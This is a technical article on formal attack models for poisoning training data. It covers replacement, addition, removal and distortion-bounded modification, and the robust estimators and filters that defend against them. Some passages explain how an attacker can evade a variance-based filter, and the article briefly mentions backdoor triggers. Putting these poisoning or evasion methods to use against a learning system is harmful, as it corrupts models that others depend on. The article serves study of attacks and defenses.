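# Attack models for corrupting training data: replacing, modifying and removing samples

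## What an attack model on training data specifies

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning system learns. A learning algorithm, or learner, takes a collection of samples (the training data) and returns something that makes predictions or estimates, such as a spam filter, an image classifier or just an average. Often each sample pairs an input with a label, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam". Anyone who can influence the samples can influence the result without touching the learner. Many people can do this, because developers gather much of their data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for automated collectors to pick up, and others who send samples directly to a chatbot or a spam filter.

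An attack model states precisely what is assumed about an attacker who tampers with training data. It specifies which operation the attacker may perform on the data, the budget that limits it, what the attacker knows, when the attacker acts and what the attacker wants to achieve. The harm an attacker can do depends on these assumptions, so the claim that a learner "withstands 10% poisoning" means very little without them.

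A toy example shows the differences. A learner computes the mean of 100 numbers, 60 zeros and 40 ones, and gets 0.40. The attacker wants to raise the mean.

### Four operations

S denotes the genuine training data, S′ the data the learner receives, |S| the number of samples in S, and b the budget. S and S′ are multisets, so values can repeat and order does not matter. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, describe each kind of attacker by the set of all datasets S′ the attacker could produce from S. The definitions of addition, removal and replacement below follow theirs.

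Sample addition inserts up to b fakes and leaves the genuine samples in place:

Add_b(S) = { S′ : S ⊆ S′ and |S′| ≤ |S| + b }

With ten extra ones the learner receives 60 zeros and 50 ones, and the mean is 50/110, or 0.455.

Sample removal deletes up to b genuine samples and adds nothing:

Rem_b(S) = { S′ : S′ ⊆ S and |S′| ≥ |S| − b }

Without ten of the zeros the mean is 40/90, or 0.444.

Sample replacement takes out up to b genuine samples and puts arbitrary ones in their place:

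Rep_b(S) = { S′ : |S′| = |S| and |S ∩ S′| ≥ |S| − b }

If ten zeros become ones, the mean is 0.50.

Distortion-bounded modification needs one more ingredient, a distance d between individual samples. Number the genuine samples z₁, …, zₙ. The attacker may shift each of them, but only a little:

Mod_δ(S) = { (z′₁, …, z′ₙ) : d(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) ≤ δ for every i }

With δ = 0.05, the attacker can raise all 100 values by 0.05, bringing the mean to 0.45. A looser version limits only the average distortion, (1/n) Σ d(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) ≤ δ. Under this limit, an attacker could leave 95 values alone and change five zeros to ones, which also gives a mean of 0.45.

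Replacing a sample combines removing one and adding another. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats deleting k samples and inserting k new ones as the same as modifying k samples. (Its "modify" allows any change, so it means replacement here.) This is why the attacker in the example can reach 0.50 with ten replacements, but would need twenty added ones or twenty deleted zeros using addition or removal alone. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) finds essentially the same factor of two in the much more general problem of telling two distributions apart.

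Some attack models restrict the operation further. Label flipping is a replacement in which the input must stay the same. In a clean-label attack, the attacker perturbs the inputs, but the labels still look correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both.

The operations also require different levels of access. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard adding samples as a more realistic threat than changing existing ones, because changing them normally requires breaking into a database and adding them does not. They make an exception for data owners, who have full access from the start and may, for example, alter their photographs before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them.

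### Distances between datasets

A budget limits how far the corrupted dataset S′ may be from the original dataset S, so each attack model includes a notion of distance between datasets.

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. A replacement attacker with budget b can produce any dataset that, after some reordering, lies within Hamming distance b of the original. Adding or removing samples changes the length, so Hamming distance does not apply. The symmetric difference, |S \ S′| + |S′ \ S|, counts the samples that occur in one dataset but not the other. Adding a fake sample or deleting a real one counts as one, and replacing a sample counts as two.

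The total variation distance between the original samples and the samples after the attack is ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, summed over all values v, where p(v) is the share of the original samples that have value v and q(v) is the share after the attack. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give an equivalent definition that is often easier to think with. If each draw from p is paired with a draw from q so that the two agree as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they differ. Such a pairing is called a coupling.

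Earth mover's distance also uses the best coupling, but it takes into account how far each sample moves. It is the smallest possible average of d(x, x′) over pairs of partners. A sample that moves by 0.05 adds a twentieth as much to this average as one that moves by 1.

| Attack on the 100 values | Mean | Hamming | Symmetric difference | Total variation | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
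| Add ten ones | 0.455 | undefined | 10 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Remove ten zeros | 0.444 | undefined | 10 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Replace ten zeros by ones | 0.50 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Raise every value by 0.05 | 0.45 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 0.05 |

When all values are zeros and ones, every move has length 1, so total variation and earth mover's distance are equal. They differ in the bottom row, where no value moved by more than 0.05, but total variation takes its maximum of 1 because none of the shifted values occurs in the original data. If the attacker instead replaces a single zero by 1,000, total variation is only 0.01, while earth mover's distance is 10. A small budget in one of these distances can therefore correspond to a very large one in the other.

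*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) unifies such budgets through a cost function ρ(z, z′), which gives the cost of turning z into z′. The attacker may make any changes whose average cost is at most 1. If every change costs 1/η, the attacker can replace up to a share η of the data. An infinite cost forbids a change, so label flipping is the case where altering an input has infinite cost. Setting ρ(z, z′) = d(z, z′)/δ limits the average distortion to δ, which is a budget in earth mover's distance.

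### When fakes may take any value

The fakes in the example were ones, a value that already occurs in the data, but the definition of Add_b does not require this. If the attacker may insert any number, one fake is enough to set the mean to any value. For example, adding 465 makes the total 505 and the mean 505/101 = 5. In general, a target mean of t requires a fake of 101t − 40. Replacement works the same way, so changing one zero to 460 also gives a mean of 5.

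Removal cannot do this, because the remaining data is a subset of the genuine data, and the mean of a non-empty set of numbers lies between its smallest and largest members. An attacker who deletes all 60 zeros gets a mean of 1, the highest possible. With a budget of ten deletions, the mean stays between 30/90 and 40/90 (0.333 and 0.444). A distortion limit of δ also bounds the mean, which moves by at most the average distortion and so stays within δ of 0.40.

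Two things soften the contrast. First, many systems reject impossible values, such as a film rating of 465 stars. If added values must lie between 0 and 1, ten of them can raise the mean to at most 0.455. Second, the damage depends on the learner as well as the attacker, and an attack model describes only the attacker. If the learner computes the median instead, the result is 0 for the original data and stays 0 whether the attacker adds the value 465, adds ten ones or deletes ten zeros. Replacing ten zeros with ones leaves 50 of each, which raises the median to 0.5 under the usual convention for ties.

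### What the attacker knows, and when

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues followed standard security practice and treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge. They were unsure how much a defender gains by keeping the training data secret.

Later work divides attackers' knowledge more finely. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels among attackers who aim at general damage. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker has all of these except the test data. A training-data-only attacker has only the training data, and Lu and colleagues found that existing attacks of this kind often fail against deep neural networks. If the learner uses random numbers, it also matters whether the attacker can predict them. Gao and colleagues let their standard attacker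 know the learner's random seed, and call an attacker "weak" if the learner draws fresh randomness after the corruption.

Attack models also differ in what the attacker knows when it chooses the corruption. An adaptive adversary chooses after seeing the drawn sample, while an oblivious adversary must choose beforehand and so in effect corrupts the distribution D from which the samples come. In Huber contamination, the oblivious form of addition, the learner draws from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE, where the attacker can choose any distribution E. In subtractive contamination, the oblivious form of removal, the attacker chooses an event with probability at least 1 − η under D, and the learner draws from D conditioned on that event. In the oblivious form of replacement, the attacker can substitute any distribution within total variation distance η of D.

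If D yields a one with probability 0.40 and η is 0.10, these attackers can raise that probability to 0.46, 0.444 and 0.50 respectively. Only the figure for addition differs from the 100-value example, because in the mixture the fakes make up 10% of the final data, which means adding eleven fakes, rather than ten, to 100 genuine samples.

Seeing the sample can help the attacker greatly against a badly chosen algorithm. Blanc and colleagues describe a contrived algorithm that takes a large sample of fair coin flips and reports whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker can barely change how often the answer is yes. An adaptive attacker can count the heads and make the answer yes every time by altering at most 50 flips.

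Blanc and Valiant proved that any algorithm that works on n samples against an oblivious attacker has a counterpart that works against an adaptive one. The counterpart collects a larger sample, lets the attacker corrupt it, and runs the original algorithm on n samples picked from it at random. The attacker cannot tell in advance which samples will be used. A sample of order n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴ is enough, where k is the number of values the attacker can change a given sample to and ε is the discrepancy one is willing to accept. For removal, k is 2, since a sample is either kept or removed. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset does not make it much more robust, which partly settles the doubt that Barreno and colleagues had raised. But for n = 1,000, n⁴ alone is 10¹², so the theorem is of limited help to someone with a fixed dataset.

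### What the attacker wants

Barreno and colleagues described attackers' goals along two axes, using a network intrusion detector as their example. One axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one point or a small set of points, to indiscriminate ones. The other separates attacks on integrity, which get an intrusion classified as normal traffic, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the administrators switch the detector off. Recent surveys mostly use three categories instead: general damage to accuracy, targeted errors on chosen test cases, and backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. As Goldblum and colleagues stress, the attacker must therefore be able to plant the trigger in an input after deployment, in addition to tampering with the training data.

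The attacker's goal determines how to score an attack. Suppose the mean of the 100 values matters only because an alarm goes off at 0.45. The attacker then needs to add ten ones, delete twelve zeros or replace five zeros with ones, and further changes bring no benefit.

Knowing the test case in advance makes the attacker much stronger. Someone who wants general damage has to corrupt the data once, and the same corrupted data applies to all test cases. In the setting of Gao and colleagues, the attacker sees the test case first and may use the whole budget on it, and the analysis allows a different corruption for every test case. They proved that learning remains possible if the budget is a vanishing share of the training data. If it is a constant share, the attacker can drive the expected error to one on some problems.

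### Origins

The oldest of these attack models comes from statistics. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of data that are normally distributed except for a fraction ε of gross errors. The observations follow (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the normal distribution and H is an unknown distribution. Huber was concerned with bad measurements rather than attacks, but a guarantee that holds for every H also holds for an H chosen by an attacker.

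In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li credit Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) with starting the study of malicious errors in learning from examples. Each example the learner requests has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows the concept to be learned, the distributions and the learner's internal state. This resembles replacement, except that the genuine samples lost are chosen at random. With an error probability of 0.10 and an adversary who always supplies a one, the expected mean in the running example is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.46, the same as under Huber's mixture. Blanc and colleagues proved that Huber's model, Valiant's and adaptive addition are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time. Kearns and Li also considered a stronger adversary who may alter a fixed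 fraction of the sample in any way, which statisticians now call strong contamination. In the running example, that adversary would change only zeros and raise the mean to 0.50.

Computer security researchers came to the subject separately. Barreno and colleagues used the word "causative" for attacks that alter the training process through the training data, and "exploratory" for those that only probe a finished system. Zhao and colleagues credit them with introducing poisoning attacks, which is fair for the security literature, although Valiant's adversary is two decades older. The name "poisoning" came into use later, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) still explains it using the term "causative".

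## Replacing samples with arbitrary ones

An attacker who replaces samples adds fakes to the data and removes genuine samples. The fakes are more conspicuous because they can take any value, but losing the genuine samples also does harm. If an attacker turns ten zeros into ones in the earlier example of 60 zeros and 40 ones, a defender with a perfect detector can remove every fake. That leaves 50 zeros and 40 ones, with a mean of 0.444 instead of the true 0.40. If the attacker had only added ten ones, the same detector would have restored the mean to 0.40.

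The loss can be much worse. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a family of distributions in which one value x has probability η, no other single value has positive probability, and x is also the mean. With clean data, the mean can be found by drawing samples until a value repeats, since only x can. An attacker who can replace a share η of the samples can remove the copies of x. The remaining original samples carry no information about the mean, so identifying the fakes does not help.

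Deleting samples shifts the mean less when less of the data lies far from it. For a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), deleting the lowest 10% raises the mean by 0.195, and deleting the lowest 1% raises it by 0.027. Every guarantee against replacement therefore depends on an assumption about the genuine data, usually about how much of it lies far from the mean.

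### The strong contamination model

Strong contamination is the standard formal version of replacement in statistics. It has four steps.

1. The learner chooses a sample size n.
2. Nature draws a dataset S of n independent samples from an unknown distribution X, which belongs to a known family.
3. The attacker inspects S and picks any S′ in Rep_b(S), where b = ηn and 0 < η < 1/2.
4. The learner receives S′ and must estimate some property of X, such as its mean μ.

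An estimator has error at most α in this model if, with high probability over the draw of S, its estimate lies within α of μ for every S′ that the attacker could have picked. The attacker is adaptive, and the fakes need not come from any distribution. The model's name is not quite settled. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses "strong contamination" for an attacker who sees the genuine samples but can only add to them.

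The ordinary mean has no error bound in this model, since a single replacement can set it to any value. The median is much more robust. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker replaces a share η of the samples, all from below the median, with large values. The new median is then the value originally at the (50 + 100η)th percentile. With η = 0.10 and normal data, this is the 60th percentile, 0.253 standard deviations above the true mean, whether the fakes lie at 3 or at 3 million. A finite sample of size n adds ordinary sampling error, and Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the guarantee as O(1/√n + η) with 95% probability for η below 1/3, where O(·) leaves out constant factors.

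More data shrinks the 1/√n term but not the η term, which no estimator can remove. Consider two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are 0.507 apart. Their total variation distance is 0.20, so an equal mixture of the two is within 0.10 of each. An attacker with η = 0.10 can make the data look like draws from this mixture whichever of the two is the true distribution. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.253 in one of them. The median is therefore as good as any estimator for normal data in one dimension.

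The same argument explains why η must stay below one half. Let P and Q be any two distributions, however far apart. If the true distribution is P, the attacker can replace a random half of the samples with draws from Q, and if it is Q, with draws from P. In both cases the learner receives half its samples from each distribution, in random order, and cannot tell which half is genuine. Kearns and Li note that in classification, an error rate of one half can likewise turn the labels into fair coin flips. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention that researchers have built algorithms that tolerate much more corruption, but these return a short list of candidate answers instead of one.

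### Filtering in many dimensions

The median is no longer a simple solution when each sample has many coordinates, as real data usually do. If the genuine samples are normal in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, a typical sample lies about √d from the mean, which is 100 when d = 10,000. An attacker can shift the mean by about 5 by placing 5% of the data at distance 100, all in the same direction. These fakes are no farther out than typical genuine samples, so deleting distant points does not remove them.

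Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order η√d. So can the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples. The Tukey median, a point that lies near the middle of the data in every direction, reduces the error to order η, but computing it is NP-hard. Kamath writes that until 2016 every known method either took time exponential in d or had an error that grew with d. That year two groups, one of which included Kamath, found efficient methods that largely avoid both problems.

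One of these methods is filtering. It repeats the following steps on the current dataset, which at the start is S′:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, a table from which one can read off the variance of the data in any direction.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance, and call that variance λ. (In the language of linear algebra, v is the top eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue.)
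3. If λ is at most 1 + Cη log(1/η), for a suitable constant C, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise project every sample onto v, so that each becomes a single number.
5. Find a threshold L such that many more of these numbers lie further than L from the centre than a normal distribution would produce.
6. Delete the samples beyond L and go back to step 1.

The stopping rule works because fakes cannot shift the mean without inflating the variance. If a share η of the data shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those samples must lie about δ/η away in that direction on average, which adds about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance. In the example, δ = 5 and η = 0.05, which gives 500 (closer to 475 in fact, because the centre moves too). The variance should be 1, so the attack is obvious in that direction even though no individual sample looks odd. Conversely, if the excess variance is only of order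 η log(1/η), the fakes can have shifted the mean by at most about η√log(1/η).

Step 6 also deletes some genuine samples. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for normal data with a small enough η, there is always a threshold at which fewer than a third of the deleted samples are genuine. Each round therefore brings the dataset closer to the original, and overall the filter deletes fewer than half as many genuine samples as fakes.

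The samples that the attacker removed still affect the estimate. To limit their effect, Diakonikolas and Kane require the original dataset to be stable, meaning that no matter which share η of it is removed, the mean in every direction stays within δ of the true mean and the variance within δ²/η of 1. A dataset of order d/η² samples from a normal distribution meets this condition with high probability, for a δ of order η√log(1/η). In the example, a threshold of 20 catches all the fakes, but if the attacker made room for them by deleting the lowest 5% of the genuine samples in direction v, the filtered mean is still 0.109 too high. The same bias remained after perfect detection in the toy example, and the filter cannot undo it.

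An attacker can evade the filter by placing the fakes two standard deviations out in direction v instead of 100. The fakes then shift the mean by 0.1 and bring the variance to 1.14. With C = 1 the stopping limit is 1.15, so the filter returns the contaminated mean unchanged. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain the extra √log(1/η) by noting that a sample stands out along a single direction only once it is about √log(1/η) standard deviations from the rest, so the attacker can hide all the fakes just inside that distance.

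The table compares the errors of these estimators for a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. It omits constants and the √(d/n) sampling error, which exists even without an attack.

| Estimator | Error due to replacement | With d = 10,000 and η = 0.05 | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | unlimited | unlimited | yes |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | η√d | 5 | yes |
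| Tukey median | η | 0.05 | no |
| Filtering | η√log(1/η) | 0.087 | yes |

Filtering is worse than the Tukey median by a factor that hardly matters unless η is tiny. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this factor for attackers who only add samples.

Few real datasets are normally distributed. A weaker assumption is only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. The achievable error then rises to order σ√η, again on top of the sampling error. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, σ√η is 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for filtering on normal data.

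The removal half of the attack is enough to show that no estimator can do better. Suppose 99% of the samples are 0 and 1% are 10, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. An attacker with η = 0.01 can change the tens to zeros, which makes the data look exactly like samples from a distribution that produces only zeros. An estimator must give the same answer for both distributions, and since their means differ by 0.1, its error is at least 0.05 on one of them. This example doesn't apply to normal distributions, which have very little probability that far from the mean.

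An extreme value may well be genuine, so a fixed threshold is a poor way to filter such data. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter that scores the most extreme samples in direction v by their squared distance from the centre, then deletes each with a probability proportional to its score. On average, it deletes at least as many fake samples as genuine ones. They report that a randomised filter typically needs only a small, constant number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers.

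### Malicious and nasty noise

In classification, the learner must find a rule that labels new inputs correctly. Its error is the probability that the rule mislabels an input drawn from the genuine distribution. Learning theorists have studied two forms of replacement in this setting, which differ in who chooses the genuine examples to be replaced.

In the malicious noise model, which Kearns and Li took from Valiant, the attacker controls a random subset of the examples, with each example included with probability η. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) lets the attacker see all n examples, choose which ones to remove, and replace them with arbitrary examples. The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, so it averages ηn. Apart from this random number of replacements, nasty noise is strong contamination applied to labelled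 data.

Kearns and Li proved that if malicious noise corrupts a fraction η of the examples, a learner's error cannot go below η/(1 − η), for any class of rules that meets a very weak condition. Bshouty and colleagues proved a limit of 2η for nasty noise. If the attacker corrupts 10% of the examples, these limits are 11.1% and 20%. Both hold for any amount of data and computing time.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a short argument for nasty noise, similar to the one about two normal distributions. Suppose two rules agree everywhere except on one input x\*, which has probability 2η. With η = 0.10, about 200 of 1,000 examples are copies of x\*, all with the same correct label. The attacker flips the label on half of them, so the learner sees about 100 copies with each label, whichever rule is true. The learner must choose one label for x\*, and under one of the two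 rules that choice is wrong on 20% of future inputs.

Malicious noise gives the attacker less power because the examples to be replaced are picked at random, and most of them are not copies of x\*. Suppose x\* has probability 0.111, so that 1,000 examples contain about 111 copies. If 100 examples are picked, about 11 of them are copies of x\*. The attacker can replace all 100 with copies of x\* that have the wrong label, matching the 100 correct copies that remain. If x\* were any more common, the correct label would be in the majority. The two labels balance when (1 − η)p = η, where p is the probability of x\*, so p = η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li's proof uses four inputs because their learner can ask for positive and negative examples separately, but it leads to the same equation.

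They also showed that the limit can be far stricter for a learner that sees examples of only one kind. For rules that say "all of these conditions hold", with conditions chosen from k yes-or-no variables, a learner with only positive examples can tolerate only noise rates below ε/(k − 1). With 11 variables and a target error of 10%, the noise rate must be below 1%.

With unlimited computing time, learners can come close to both general limits by searching for the rule that agrees with the most received examples, provided the class of rules has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this brute-force search reduces the error to order η under either kind of noise, but that efficient algorithms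 can perform very differently under the two when the distribution of inputs is fixed.

The argument about x\* assumes that the learner must commit to one label. A rule that tosses a coin on x\* is wrong only half the time there, whichever label is correct. Blanc worked out how much randomizing helps in general. Under malicious noise, the best possible error falls by half, to η/(2(1 − η)). Under nasty noise, it falls to 3η/2 if the learner must handle any distribution of inputs, and to η if the distribution is known. At 10% corruption, the best possible error is 5.6% instead of 11.1% under malicious noise, and 15% or 10% instead of 20% under nasty noise.

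Two of Blanc's observations make the result for randomised classifiers more practical. First, a learner can get the lower figure without a full description of the input distribution if it has a large enough set of unlabelled inputs that the attacker has not touched. Second, if no single input is common, one can convert a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with about the same error. The older limits therefore depend on inputs that occur often, like x\*.

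### Attacks with about √n replacements

All of these limits concern an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of the data and wants the overall error to be high. An attacker with a narrower goal may need far fewer replacements. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider any undesirable outcome of training, such as a model that misclassifies one particular test input. Let p be the probability of this outcome without an attack, taken over the random draw of n training examples. They proved that an attacker can raise it to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than

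√(n ln(1/(pγ)))

examples. With a million examples and p = γ = 0.01, this comes to 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data, to turn a 1% chance of failure into a 99% chance. All the substituted examples carry correct labels, so checking labels would not expose the attack.

The proof uses concentration of measure, a fact about high-dimensional probability. For example, 10,000 fair coin flips have about a 1% chance of giving 5,117 heads or more. But 99% of all sequences have at least 4,884 heads, so changing 233 flips is enough to bring almost any sequence up to 5,117. The general theorem covers every set of outcomes with probability p, however irregular, and gives a larger number, 303 in this case. For a learner, the sequence is the training set, and the target is the collection of training sets that lead to the bad outcome. If a member of this collection is close enough to the actual training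 set, the attacker swaps it in, and otherwise does nothing. Every member could have arisen naturally, so its labels are correct.

The theorem assumes a powerful attacker who knows the learner, the correct labelling rule and, for a targeted attack, the test input. In the original version, the attacker also sees the whole training set before changing anything and has unlimited computing power. The learner must be deterministic, unless the bad outcome is defined directly in terms of the training data.

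Later work weakened the last two assumptions. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives polynomial-time attacks, but only for outcomes that are already fairly likely. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends this to any p that is at least one over a polynomial in n, using a number of replacements that is optimal up to a constant factor. Its attacker decides on each example in order, without seeing later ones. Polynomial time is a theoretical standard, though, and the attacker must be able to test repeatedly whether a candidate training set would produce the bad outcome.

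The attacker must be able to choose which examples to replace. Etesami and colleagues contrast their result with earlier attacks in which the examples open to tampering are selected at random, as under malicious noise. If each example is open to tampering with probability q, those attacks raise the probability of the bad outcome by an amount of order q. For q = 0.003, that is a fraction of a percentage point, whereas an attacker who chooses the examples can make success almost certain with about the same number of replacements.

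These attacks are consistent with the guarantees for the median and for filtering. In the coin example, the attacker pushes the share of heads from around 0.50 to 0.5117, which is a tiny error in an estimate. It matters only if something important depends on reaching 5,117 heads. Etesami and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, noting that robust learning algorithms limit the overall error, while these attacks raise the probability of one chosen event. A model can misclassify the attacker's test input even if it classifies nearly all other inputs correctly.

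The attack's weakness is its dependence on p. The formula contains only the logarithm of 1/p, so making the bad outcome a thousand times rarer barely raises the number of replacements the attacker needs. But if the bad outcome is exponentially rare, with p = e^(−n/100), the formula gives about n/10 replacements, a fixed share of the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the usual arguments in learning theory do not give error probabilities that small. Some learners do achieve them on most inputs, so learning can survive a targeted attacker who replaces only a vanishing share of the data. Such a learner may still be vulnerable on a few inputs, as long as these make up a vanishing share of the test cases.

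## How a distortion limit is defined and what theory says about it

A distortion limit restricts how far an attacker can move the samples, whereas an attacker who replaces samples can turn a genuine one into anything. The limit is a suitable model for attackers who want to stay unnoticed and for data with small errors everywhere. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of tissue images from hospitals with slightly different imaging techniques. Every image from one hospital may be slightly distorted without any of them being an outlier.

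### The parts of a distortion budget

"Distortion of at most 0.05" does not specify how to measure the change to one sample, how many samples the attacker may alter, whether labels may change, or whether the limit applies to each sample or to the average.

Most attack models measure the change to one sample with a norm, which combines the changes to all its coordinates into a single number. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, for example, each pixel is a coordinate with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

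| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.01 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ (not strictly a norm) | number of changed pixels | 10,000 | 1 |
| ℓ₁ | sum of the changes | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.01 | 1 |

A limit of 0.05 in ℓ∞ allows the faint change to the whole image but not the single bright dot. A limit of five pixels in ℓ₀ does the opposite. The two changes have the same ℓ₂ norm, so an ℓ₂ limit can't separate them.

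Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define a bounded model for samples that consist of an input x and a label y. The attacker picks at most b of them (the paper writes n for this number) and changes each within two limits, ε for the input and ν for the label:

‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε and ‖yᵢ − y′ᵢ‖_q ≤ ν

All other samples stay unchanged. Sosnin and colleagues measure changes to inputs and to numerical labels, such as prices, with ℓ∞. They use ℓ₀ for class labels, so the label cannot change when ν = 0 and can become any other class when ν = 1.

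Several familiar attacks are special cases. The attacker can change only the inputs when ν = 0, as in clean-label attacks, and only the labels when ε = 0, as in label flipping. If b equals the size of the dataset, the attacker can shift every sample a little. If ε covers the whole range of possible inputs and ν = 1, the attacker can replace b samples freely. Sosnin and colleagues still define replacement separately, because the range allowed for a new sample then does not depend on the sample it replaces.

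Setting ν = 0 describes a clean-label attack only when ε is small enough. If ε is large enough for an attacker to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, the unchanged label "dog" no longer looks correct.

### Replacement as a special case of the average limit

Blanc and Valiant's cost function already covered replacement by giving every change the same cost. In terms of distortion, an unchanged sample counts as 0 and a changed one as 1, however large the change:

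d(z, z′) = 0 if z = z′, and 1 otherwise

If a changed sample has distortion 1 and an unchanged sample has distortion 0, the average distortion is the share of samples that the attacker changed. Limiting this average to η is therefore the same as replacement with budget b = ηn. A limit on each sample's distortion would not work, because a limit below 1 would forbid every change and a limit of 1 would let the attacker change the whole dataset.

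Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, apply this distance to two binary sources that produce ones with probabilities p and q. Making one source look like the other takes an average distortion of |p − q|. Their attacker alters data that a finished detector will examine, but the same calculation applies to training data.

### The average limit as a Wasserstein ball

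When d measures how far a sample moved, the average limit becomes a limit on earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. It belongs to a family with one member for each r ≥ 1:

W_r(P, Q) = min (E[d(X, Y)^r])^(1/r)

The Wasserstein distance W_r(P, Q) between the clean distribution P and the corrupted distribution Q is the minimum of (E[d(X, Y)^r])^(1/r) over all couplings of a draw X from P with a draw Y from Q, where d(X, Y) is the distance a sample moves. An attacker who can move samples by at most δ on average can choose any Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ δ, which is a ball of radius δ around P. W₂ limits the root-mean-square movement, which penalises long moves more heavily. As r goes to infinity, only the longest move counts, so W∞ limits how far each sample can move. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses a W∞ ball to describe attackers who alter training inputs but keep them correctly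 labelled.

The choice of r matters most when the attacker concentrates on a few samples. If the limit δ is 0.05 and the attacker moves only one of 100 samples, that sample can move by 5 under W₁, 0.5 under W₂ and 0.05 under W∞. In general, a single sample out of n can move by δn^(1/r), so in a large dataset an average limit barely restricts how far a single sample can move.

### Means, medians and variances

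An average limit does restrain the mean. If m is the mean of the original samples and m′ the mean after the attack, then

|m′ − m| = |(1/n) Σ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)| ≤ (1/n) Σ |z′ᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ δ

The attacker reaches δ by moving samples in a single direction, and it doesn't matter how the budget is divided among them. The same derivation works for samples with many coordinates if d is Euclidean length. Replacement has no such bound because a single extreme value can move the mean anywhere.

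Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call mean estimation "trivial" under W₁ corruption for this reason. The bound extends to the average of any function whose output never changes by more than its input does. It does not extend to variances, because squaring can amplify a change in the input.

*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) gives an example in which the limit δ applies to the average movement over all n samples. The attacker moves two samples by δn/2 each, in opposite directions. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, each moves by 250 and the average movement is 0.05. The mean does not change, but a variance of 1 rises to about 13.5. If the limit of 0.05 applied to each sample instead, the variance could rise to at most about 1.1.

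Zhu and colleagues repair such estimates by assuming that the genuine distribution has bounded fourth moments, which limits the probability of extreme values. Their method looks for a distribution that meets this condition and is close to the received data, then computes the second moments from it. With enough data, the error is of order δ^(2/3) when the fourth moments are at most 1. For δ = 0.05, this is about 0.14, ignoring a constant factor.

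The median is surprisingly sensitive to small shifts. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With an average budget of 0.05 per sample, the attacker can take all the samples between 0 and 0.51, about 19% of the data, and move them up to 0.51. Half the data then lies at or above 0.51, so the median has moved about ten times as far as the mean can under the same budget. Outliers instead tend to move the mean more than the median.

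| Largest shift of the estimate | Average movement of 0.05 | 5% of samples replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | unlimited |
| Median | 0.51 | 0.13 |

This is why the two kinds of damage need different remedies. Against outliers, an estimator should ignore how far away a sample lies. Against small shifts that cost more the further they go, the actual distances carry useful information, and the median throws most of it away. (If every single sample can move by at most 0.05, so can the median, and the problem disappears.)

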